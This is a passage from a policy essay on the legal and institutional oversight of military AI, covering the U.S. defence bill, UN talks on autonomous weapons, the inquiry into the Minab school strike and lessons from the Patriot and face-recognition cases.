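No section heading in those two titles refers to nuclear launch or to general rules on supervision, termination or target-selection records. Negotiators may still have kept the Senate committee's rules elsewhere in the bill, because Congress often puts AI policy much later in a defence act. The 2026 act's assessment team, for example, is in Title XV. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the Senate's four main protections survived, and the Pentagon has no new statutory duty to provide any of them until a bill becomes law.

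### Cuts to the operational test office

Since 1983, Congress has relied on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to find out whether weapons work. The armed services carry out the tests. The director's office approves the test plans for major programmes, watches the tests and reports its own conclusions to the defence secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and give up its contractors. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and delayed new weapons. This year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's text would give the office the new job of making sure that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries".

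The office will probably watch fewer tests and accept more of what the services report. If it oversaw 200 programmes, an illustrative figure, a staff of 94 would have about two each and a staff of 46 would have more than four each. A tester with four programmes can still read the results, but may no longer have time to notice that every trial took place in clear weather or that the agent was given only current records.

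As Hegseth says, the services have their own testers, but those testers work for organisations that want the weapon. The director's reports gave Congress a second opinion. Bringing testers in earlier is one way to avoid delays, and the cut makes that harder too. In a separate study, GAO described testers' current role as reactive and suggested that better policies could make it "proactive".

Section 212 might make the office's annual reports easier to obtain, which would help outsiders if the office keeps enough staff to write useful ones.

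### Parliament's role in Britain

Britain's Parliament has less formal power over military AI than Congress does. It does not pass a detailed defence act each year. The House of Commons votes on the government's spending plans as a whole and has not rejected them for more than a century. The Ministry of Defence wrote its AI directive, JSP 936, without needing a parliamentary vote, and can change it without one.

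British ministers sit in Parliament, however, so members can question the defence secretary regularly and in person. Select committees, small cross-party groups that examine each department, can call witnesses and publish reports. The government has to reply to these reports but doesn't have to accept them.

A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 on AI in weapons. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to give Parliament enough information to scrutinise its policy. The government refused to adopt a definition. The committee, which Parliament had set up only for that inquiry, no longer existed to press the government when AI agents came into wide use.

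Secrecy limits British legislators more than American ones. The Commons Defence Committee has no general right to see classified papers. The Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material, but it concentrates on the intelligence agencies and some related defence work. Ministers can also withhold the most sensitive information from it. A member who wanted the error rate of a British targeting agent would probably have to ask a minister, who could decline for security reasons. The Ministry of Defence might not have a complete list of its AI tools, since it doesn't track all AI use centrally.

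The British system can still work quickly when a minister's career is at stake. A defence secretary who misled the Commons about a strike would be expected to resign if someone found out, even without a new law or a court ruling.

### Do detailed laws age badly?

The Pentagon objects to tighter rules mainly because they could slow it down. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Senator Rounds warned that an AI policy could be out of date in six months, and that risk is greater for a statute, which only Congress can change. A commander whose signals are jammed might also have to follow a rule that made sense in Washington but gets soldiers killed in the field.

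U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, gives this objection some support. Under the bill, if an uncrewed vehicle or vessel lost contact, its weapons could not select and attack any target that an operator hadn't already chosen. That would sensibly stop a drone from hunting for trucks on its own, but as worded, it would also stop an uncrewed ship from shooting down a missile aimed at it.

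The bill also makes a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. This would prevent the department from blaming the software. But the bill defines that person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could be a four-star general on another continent. The general would have to independently review any previously unauthorised target before the weapon attacked it, and would either delay attacks or approve whatever staff sent. It would work better to designate the officer who approved the mission.

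Schiff's bill also refers to the department's AI principles and its 2022 plan as they stood on 1 January 2025. Fixing those versions in law may be deliberate, since it would keep the department from meeting its duties by redefining Responsible AI, a term it redefined in January 2026. It also seems likely to make the law outdated.

Congress can also use the next defence act, which it passes almost every year, to correct mistakes. That is slower than issuing a memo, and the lapse of Section 702 shows that legislators can miss deadlines they set themselves. To allow for such delays, a statute could let the defence secretary suspend a rule for 90 days, provided he explained why to the defence committees within a week. Commanders would keep some flexibility, and the committees would learn which rules were causing trouble.

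The concern that Congress would take decisions away from commanders is weaker for the Senate committee's text, which mostly governs how engineers build a system and what it records. A commander would still choose the target. Congress has restricted commanders more directly before. In 2005, for instance, it banned cruel treatment of detainees without trying to run interrogations itself.

A law that is too specific won't suit every case. A minimum review time of ten minutes, for example, would be far too long for an incoming missile and too short for some buildings. The law could instead require the military to record how long each reviewer spent and report the figures to the committees every quarter. This would suit both cases and would still make sense after the model changes. If the median review time fell to twenty seconds, a committee could ask the commander to explain why.

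## International rules on autonomous weapons

A congressional committee can ask an American commander to explain a 20-second review, but a foreign government whose citizens died in the strike can't summon him and has to raise the matter with the United States. It can invoke a treaty both countries have joined, point to a standard the United States has publicly accepted, ask about reports the United States has agreed to file, or try to embarrass it.

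All of these work better when the commitment is specific. The law of armed conflict already requires feasible precautions, but an accuser would have to argue about what was feasible for a drone with no operator. A treaty could replace part of that argument with a question of fact, such as whether the weapon was a type permitted to attack people.

Treaties can also influence states that stay out of them. The United States never joined the 1997 landmine ban, but in 2022 it adopted most of the treaty's limits outside the Korean peninsula. Two years later, however, it sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

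### Talks that any state can block

Governments have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Military powers take part because nobody can outvote them, and a rule they accept is more likely to affect real wars, but they have little reason to hurry.

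Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from informal meetings in 2014 to the formal group of government experts that the parties set up in 2016. In 2023 the parties told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

Most proposals follow a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because their effects are too unpredictable. Regulations would limit the other weapons' targets, area of operation and duration of use, much like the limits on a ship's defensive guns. The ICRC (2026) would also ban systems designed or used to target people directly, and would restrict the rest to objectives that are military "by nature". These include tanks but not a house occupied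 by soldiers, which is a target only while they use it. This rule would have prohibited an autonomous weapon from attacking the clinic in the earlier example, even if the militia had still been there.

In September 2025 Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 states. Its main demand, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to begin negotiations using the group's draft as a "sufficient basis". The states submitted the statement again to the parties' annual meeting that November, which lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 supporting states, 66 of them CCW parties. Those 66 are just over half of the parties, but under the consensus rule a single objection can still block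 a decision to negotiate.

### The text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

According to a UN transcript, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, interpreted this as depending on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. That reading is stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which an armed service can avoid senior review by not intending to use a drone's autonomous mode. In den Bosch also said that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A drone sent to find any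 tank would count as autonomous.

The report also calls for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and steps on responsibility. But it creates no legal duties. Turkey said that even the paragraphs that use "must" only restate obligations a country already has.

The text lost several safeguards on the last day. The United States and Russia forced out a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report on the same investigation for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, adds that they removed requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation and for considering ethics. They did this in a closed session with the UN's cameras off, each with about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations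 couldn't keep up with the changes.

Tan also notes that Directive 3000.09 contains provisions similar to some that the Americans helped to remove. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, but an international text would give other governments grounds to complain, so the two positions are less contradictory than they look.

### What governments want

A week later the parties discussed the report. Most of the positions below come from the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting.

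Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It argues that existing law fully applies, that each state should choose how to control its weapons, and that autonomy can reduce the harm war does. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but an army can kill patients by mistake without clearly breaking that law, as in the clinic example.

The United States praised the report and asked for more time to discuss how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The example of the tanks covered in tyres shows why the second question matters. But delay also benefits a country that is free to field these weapons in the meantime. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that both the United States and Russia consider existing law sufficient.

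China supports developing rules within the CCW, but its statement left open whether they should be binding. In earlier papers it proposed banning only weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop after launch. Almost any weapon with an off switch would fall outside such a ban, so China could support it without giving up much.

India wants the experts to keep deliberating. It argues that states face different threats and that hasty rules could stigmatise technology with peaceful uses. It also suggested that governments use the meetings to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. This would make governments mildly accountable without a treaty, since each would have to describe its practice to others who could ask questions.

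Austria, one of the most active supporters of a treaty, fears that without one every country will interpret the law in its own way. It said another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument, though it would accept one with some non-binding parts. France would have accepted a mandate to negotiate but listed gaps for the experts to fill first, including legal reviews of modified systems and how accountability would work in practice. The ICRC objects to weapons that target people, partly on ethical grounds and partly for the practical reason that a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering.

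According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned the group in September 2025 against accepting a poor definition just to reach consensus, while the American delegation was confident of getting both quality and consensus. The late cuts suggest that Austria was right to worry.

### The November review conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By its midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign's August figure of more than 70 is not comparable, because it counted states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

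Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows how that proposal shrank. Løvold writes for an advocacy newsletter and makes no secret of his disappointment, but he quotes the successive drafts:

| Time | Wording on offer |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
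| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The states agreed on the last version, which leaves the instrument's legal status open and lets any party block it later. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The parties had already used "elaborate" in the experts' 2021 mandate, and Stop Killer Robots complained about it at the time. The new mandate at least refers to an instrument, whereas the old one mentioned only "possible measures".

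Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s and supporters of the cluster munitions ban did a decade later. Both treaties bind most countries, but not the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave many of the leading developers free to continue. It could still affect their allies, who would have to decide whether to host such weapons or supply parts for them. But several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, so members may abandon a ban when they feel threatened.

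### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which has voted on autonomous weapons every December since 2023.

| Year | Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The first resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The second set up consultations in New York, open to countries outside the CCW, and the third urged the CCW's parties to finish the elements with a view to future negotiations. Russia voted against all three. The United States voted for the first and against the third.

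These resolutions are recommendations, but the Assembly can also start treaty negotiations by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in den Bosch conceded in March that states would miss that deadline.

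### Voluntary commitments

The United States has preferred voluntary rules. In February 2023 it launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. Russia, China and India had not. Endorsing states promise legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, realistic testing, methods that their own personnel can audit, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nobody inspects for compliance, and a government can abandon the declaration without notice. Allies can still cite it against an endorsing state that, for instance, fields an untested targeting agent.

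Such support can fade quickly, as it did at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, 61 endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and the United States and China did not.

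### Checking what a drone is running

Even a strict treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles in their silos, but a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack may look exactly like one that doesn't. An inspector who opens a drone declared as supervised might find a camera, a radio and a processor that can run a recognition model, all of which a supervised drone might need. After the inspection, the owner could remove the approval step, perhaps by changing one setting.

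Paragraph 25 helps a little because its definition depends on what a weapon is "capable" of, so an inspector wouldn't have to prove that anyone had used the autonomous mode. But if that includes anything a software update would let a drone do, the definition covers a large share of modern drones. If only installed software counts, a state can keep the autonomous version on a server until a war starts.

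Inspecting the code would help more. A state could show inspectors its approved software, and they could compare its hash with the hash of the software on drones they pick at random. This assumes that each drone accurately reports what it is running and that an army at war lets inspectors into its depots. Turkey has already stated for the record that nothing in the September text requires anyone to share source code or training data, and other arms exporters probably take the same position.

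A drone's behaviour can also leave it unclear whether a person chose the target. If a drone hits a moving truck ten minutes after jamming cut its radio link, no operator approved the attack at that moment, but someone may have selected that truck before the link failed.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each state store a record of what the operator saw and ordered in every attack, and deposit a hash of each record with a treaty organisation. If another state challenged an attack, the state that carried it out would have to produce the record, and inspectors would check it against the hash. The organisation would hold no secrets, and the accused state couldn't fabricate a record after the complaint.

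As with the audit trails discussed earlier, a hash can't show that the record was true to begin with. A state could invent an operator, or deposit nothing for an illegal attack. Missing records are easier to catch, since the victims usually know that an attack took place. If a state left out 10 per cent of its attacks and others challenged 20 at random, the chance of hitting at least one gap would be

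$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

For this to work, the organisation would need a separate hash for each attack, and the hashes would reveal how many attacks a state carried out and when. Armies could delay the deposits by a few days, but that would give them more time to falsify records. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme is therefore better at helping an honest state clear itself than at stopping a dishonest one, and it needs a treaty that requires accused states to answer.

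Declarations would require less of states, which could publish how they review weapons and which models have an autonomous mode. Brazil submitted a paper on such confidence-building measures in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Nobody could verify the list of models in peacetime, but if soldiers later captured a drone declared as supervised and found an autonomous mode in its software, the state that owned it would have to explain the false declaration. Declarations seem the most realistic place to start, because a state can make them without opening a depot to inspection or waiting for Russia.

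### Whether the rules reach decision-support systems

An agent that ranks buildings for an officer to approve falls outside paragraph 25 if the officer's approval counts as human "intervention". The definition sets no minimum for that intervention, so a twenty-second review might be enough. The deleted clause on reviewing AI-selected targets addressed this problem more directly, although it was also part of a text about autonomous weapons.

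EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the definition may still reach some analysis software. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, roughly those a weapon needs to work. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser and could include a program that processes sensor data for a whole network if its output can feed an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review that program as part of a weapon under Article 36. But In den Bosch told delegates that the two phrases mean the same thing. If governments later disagree, his remark will support the narrower reading.

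The 2023 declaration and the REAIM texts cover decision-support systems because they deal with military AI in general, but their commitments are voluntary. The software that helped strike thousands of targets in Iran is therefore subject only to those commitments and the general law of war.

International rules on AI surveillance are even more limited. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights doesn't cover national defence, and countries that join it don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security.

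## Investigating harm and imposing consequences

People harmed by military or police software get little help from international rules, so they mostly depend on an inquiry, often run by the organisation that harmed them. Someone has to notice the harm, save the records, reconstruct events and distinguish its causes before anyone can fairly assign responsibility, compensate the victims and repair or withdraw the system.

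Three inquiries had very different outcomes. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and military boards explained both incidents within two years. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software wrongly linked him to a theft, and he won a settlement in 2024. On 28 February 2026 a missile strike killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

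### Noticing the harm

The armed forces learned of the Patriot shootings at once because their own aircraft didn't come back. Williams knew immediately that the police had the wrong man, and held the thief's picture beside his face to show them. Civilians in a war zone have more difficulty establishing who harmed them, since the attacker may be the only one who can confirm whose missile fell where. Iran also shut down the internet and kept most foreign reporters out, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), so the first reports from Minab came through state media.

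A Defense Department instruction of December 2023 sets out the United States' procedure for such reports. Commands must accept allegations from any source, including relatives and journalists. Staff check whether American forces were operating at the reported place and time, then assess whether they more likely than not harmed civilians. The commander can order a formal investigation, which may recommend discipline, and can offer victims an acknowledgement, a payment or medical care.

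Fewer people now support this work. Congress ordered the creation of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022, and Defense Secretary Hegseth slashed its staff after he took charge. The Associated Press doesn't say how many remain. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's work on harm assessments, said the cuts stopped it from updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. The cuts can't fully explain Minab, because the building had been a school for over a decade and Bryant says the list was already known to be out of date. But they removed people whose job was to find such errors.

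Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks checking results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that without such checks "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse".

### Saving the records

After a strike, American analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the missile hit its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. In the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that the first two stages took a week for the Minab strike and pointed to American responsibility, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July.

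Officials disagree about why. One told CNN that an independent investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. That is reasonable, since the intelligence agencies may have helped cause the error. Cohen's other sources said that both could have run at once and that the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, the same agency's analysis had contradicted President Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. That history gives analysts little reason to volunteer for the next review.

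The independent general reportedly submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it and allowed only a handful of officers to read the interviews with those involved in the strike. This secrecy is especially bad for learning, because other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the information.

The records in this table would show whether software contributed to the strike.

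| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Every dated version of the site's database entry | Whether the software could have read that the building was a school |
| Maven's log for the target | Whether software proposed or ranked the site, or a planner took it from an older list |
| Claude's prompts and replies about the site | Whether a summary left out a date or a warning |
| Warnings on the screen, and who dismissed them | Whether people overrode the software |
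| Requests to compare old and new images | Whether anyone checked for changes to the building |
| The no-strike list in force that day | Whether the school was on it |
| Approval times for each reviewer | How long people had to notice the mistake |

The Pentagon or its contractors should hold all of these, if the systems kept them. A cleared inspector could read them without publishing any.

### What is known about Minab

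Outside investigators have established that several munitions hit a walled compound containing both a Revolutionary Guard base and the school. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Video appeared to show Tomahawk missiles, which Iran is not known to have.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal court would require. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission concluded that American forces relied on intelligence about a senior commander at the site without adequately verifying it. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as finding "the requisite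 mental element of recklessness". The mission thinks the Americans aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, but it did not find that they set out to kill children.

According to officials cited in press reports, an analyst identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but the people who prepared targets never learned of it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, adds that the relevant computer systems didn't exchange information. CNN's sources said senior commanders, in a hurry to supply targets, also bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date.

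Accounts of the software's role conflict. O'Connor mentions reports of "an over-reliance on AI". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blame human analysts. They think the compound was taken from a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades, and say AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The Decoder states that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be right if the software drew its suggestions from the old list, because it could then have given priority to a bad entry that it hadn't created.

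Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This may be true, but outsiders can't check it against the logs, which are secret. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know Claude's role, which is plausible given how little Anthropic can see on classified networks.

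The Pentagon has released very little about its inquiry into the school strike. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had a role. In May, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise-missile base, and that it was nearly finished (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). President Trump has said both that he didn't think the strike was American and that a mistake with old intelligence was "possible". In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and the report was still secret on 26 November.

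So it isn't established that AI contributed to the strike, and it isn't established that it didn't.

### Separating the causes

The Patriot inquiries are an example of a finished analysis. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. The battery's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules for self-defence and fired, killing both airmen.

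A British board of inquiry published its findings the following year, and it named several causes:

- The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad.
- The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.
- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of who was flying.
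- The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had probably failed without warning its crew.

For each cause, an investigator can ask whether the Tornado would have survived without it. Narrower criteria would probably have saved it, and a working radio link might have. The crew made the final mistake, but their equipment and training had made that mistake easy to make. It is therefore usually unhelpful to ask whether the cause was human error or machine error.

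The second shooting killed an American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, on 2 April. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), a battery's radar showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, not fired, but the battery was in automatic mode, so readying them allowed it to fire by itself.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews "were trained to trust the system's software". It also found poor identification of friendly aircraft and weak links between units.

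In the Williams case, face recognition was the first of several errors. In 2018, a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a Detroit shop. State police ran a blurry frame from the security video through their software, which ranked an old driving-licence photograph of Williams as only the ninth most likely match. A detective then put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft. She picked Williams. She was comparing the same poor image with a man the software had selected for resembling it, so her choice was not the separate evidence it appeared to be. Police arrested Williams outside his house in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

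If the press accounts of Minab are right, the missing note, the ignored warnings and the lack of an image comparison each made the error less likely to be caught. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school. An agent with web access might have found it, but one that read only the military's database would have made the same mistake, like the agent in the clinic example. And if the database did warn commanders, part of the software worked. Adding another warning would not help much while commanders could dismiss it to save time.

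### Discipline and compensation

No public record shows that anyone faced a court-martial over the Patriot shootings. That seems fair to the crews, who had followed their rules. The lack of consequences is less satisfying in the case of the people who fielded the system, because the Science Board noted that exercises had already exposed its identification problems and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed them. Punishing the crews would have made them a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for that neglect.

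Minab may be different if commanders knowingly bypassed warnings. Command responsibility would be hard to apply because it usually requires that a subordinate committed a crime. American military law offers a simpler charge, dereliction of duty, which can be based on negligence. An international prosecution is unlikely because neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The UN mission can't punish anyone. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply.

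After earlier American strikes, the military admitted responsibility but didn't always punish anyone. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The Pentagon took responsibility in less than a month but disciplined nobody. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military published a long, partly censored report within seven months. It disciplined 16 people, but none faced criminal charges.

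The military also made condolence payments of $6,000 for each person killed in Kunduz, without accepting legal liability. At that rate, payments for the 157 identified dead in Minab would total $942,000, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile, so money is not the obstacle. But paying families inside an enemy state during a war would be difficult, and an offer would be awkward given the president's suggestion that the strike wasn't American.

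Williams received $300,000 from Detroit for a detention of about 30 hours. Federal law let him sue the city, and a court could compel the police to hand over their files. The families in Minab suffered a far greater harm, the loss of their children, but they cannot expect an American court to hear their claims or order the release of records.

### Changing the system

The settlement of June 2024 paid Williams and restricted how Detroit police use face recognition. They may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result. They also can't rely on a line-up that follows directly from one, unless they have independent evidence against the person. Officers must receive training on the technology's errors, including its higher rate of false matches for people of colour. The police also had to audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest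 warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The ban on using a line-up alone is the best of these changes because it addresses how the error spread. The audit is valuable because few wrongly accused people have a civil rights organisation to represent them, as Williams did, and some may have pleaded guilty without knowing that software had picked them out. But the rules came late. In 2023, while Williams's lawsuit was still going on, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match.

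A quick fix can also fail. According to Scharre, Patriot units responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping their launchers on standby, which stopped the automatic mode from firing. Ten days later, an order to ready the launchers removed that protection. The Army later worked on training, procedures and identification, but Hawley's pessimism about supervising such systems suggests that the deeper problem remained.

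Detroit kept face recognition, the Army kept Patriot, and the Pentagon expanded its use of Maven. Withdrawing a system would often be excessive. If old records caused the strike in Minab, the Pentagon could block any target whose entry nobody had checked within a year and keep using the rest of Maven. Twenty-five Democratic senators have asked for a "prevention and remediation plan", according to Common Dreams, but the Pentagon has not announced such a block.

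### Why the consequences differed

| | Patriot | Williams | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | British and American aircrew | A local resident | Foreign children and adults |
| Outsider with power over the organisation | An ally held its own inquiry | A federal court | Congress, which has not forced the findings out |
| Official explanation | Published | Police files came out in the lawsuit | None published |
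| Main result | Changes to training and procedures | Money and enforceable rules | None announced |

This depended on whether somebody outside the organisation could impose consequences for silence, and had little to do with the type of software. Britain could hold its own inquiry, Detroit faced a judge, and the US military had an obvious interest in not shooting down more of its own pilots. The families in Minab depend on a government at war with theirs, and the Associated Press found that some also feared retribution from Iran if they spoke out.

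Congress is the most promising outside body for investigating Minab. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has joined Democrats in saying that Congress has not received enough information. Congress could withhold money until the report arrives, as it did over the videos of strikes on suspected drug boats.

### Reporting near misses

Inquiries of this kind start after people have died, but aviation also collects reports of errors that nearly caused an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The analyst's note about the school in Minab also seems not to have reached the people who needed it.

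The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA may call with questions, then removes the names and publishes the lessons. If the Federal Aviation Administration finds out about a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days usually escapes the penalty, provided it was unintentional. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

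For military AI, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence act would create a repository for what the Arms Control Association describes as "system failures, unintended behavior, and near-miss events". Whether the final act will include the repository is unconfirmed. Senator Gillibrand's bill would separately require AI suppliers to report serious faults to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon to report them to Congress. The two measures would complement each other, since a supplier can find weaknesses through laboratory testing, but only the military sees most failures in operations.

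Suppose an agent proposes a school as a target and an officer notices. Today the officer might delete the entry, and another unit could get the same suggestion the next morning. A useful report would record the model version, the data it used, what the officer noticed and whether the entry was corrected everywhere. If the officer approved the target and bad weather cancelled the strike, that would also count as a near miss.

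People have to be willing to report, though. If a fault produces 30 near misses and each has a 5 per cent chance of being reported, the chance that at least one report arrives is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

If fear of punishment cuts the reporting rate to 1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent. These rates are invented to illustrate how a modest drop in candour could hide a fault completely.

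### Candour, punishment and disclosure

Confidential reporting works well in aviation partly because pilots share the danger. An analyst who approves a strike from another continent faces no such danger and may have less reason to admit a mistake. The people at risk can't file reports themselves. So as well as taking voluntary reports, a military scheme would need to record some events automatically, such as a reviewer rejecting a target as civilian.

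It would also need a host that neither runs the weapons nor punishes the people who use them. The Pentagon's inspector general is independent enough, but an officer might hesitate to confess to an office that investigates misconduct. The operational test office has the right expertise and no disciplinary role, though Hegseth has cut its staff by half.

People should lose protection for conduct well short of deliberate disregard. An officer who misread a blurry image and reported it the same day deserves protection, but a commander who dismissed a warning about old intelligence to save time does not. Neither should be able to classify a strike that killed civilians as a confidential "learning event", because the victims' families would then not be allowed to know what was learned.

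The US Air Force already separates these purposes after serious crashes. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use their statements to discipline them. A second board gathers its own evidence for a report that the public and the courts can see. Using two boards takes longer and duplicates interviews, but it lets the Air Force hear candid testimony and still disclose what happened. The same arrangement would suit strikes like Minab. One team could warn other commanders within days, and the other could publish the cause, the responsible offices and the planned changes without naming junior staff or revealing intelligence sources.

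Publication would still depend on the defence secretary. Hegseth has said only that the Minab report will come out "when the appropriate time is right". CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a proposal to let him withhold a broad category of unclassified records. A fixed deadline would be better. Congress could require an unclassified account within 90 days of any strike that probably killed ten or more civilians, and allow extensions only if the secretary explained them in writing to the defence committees.
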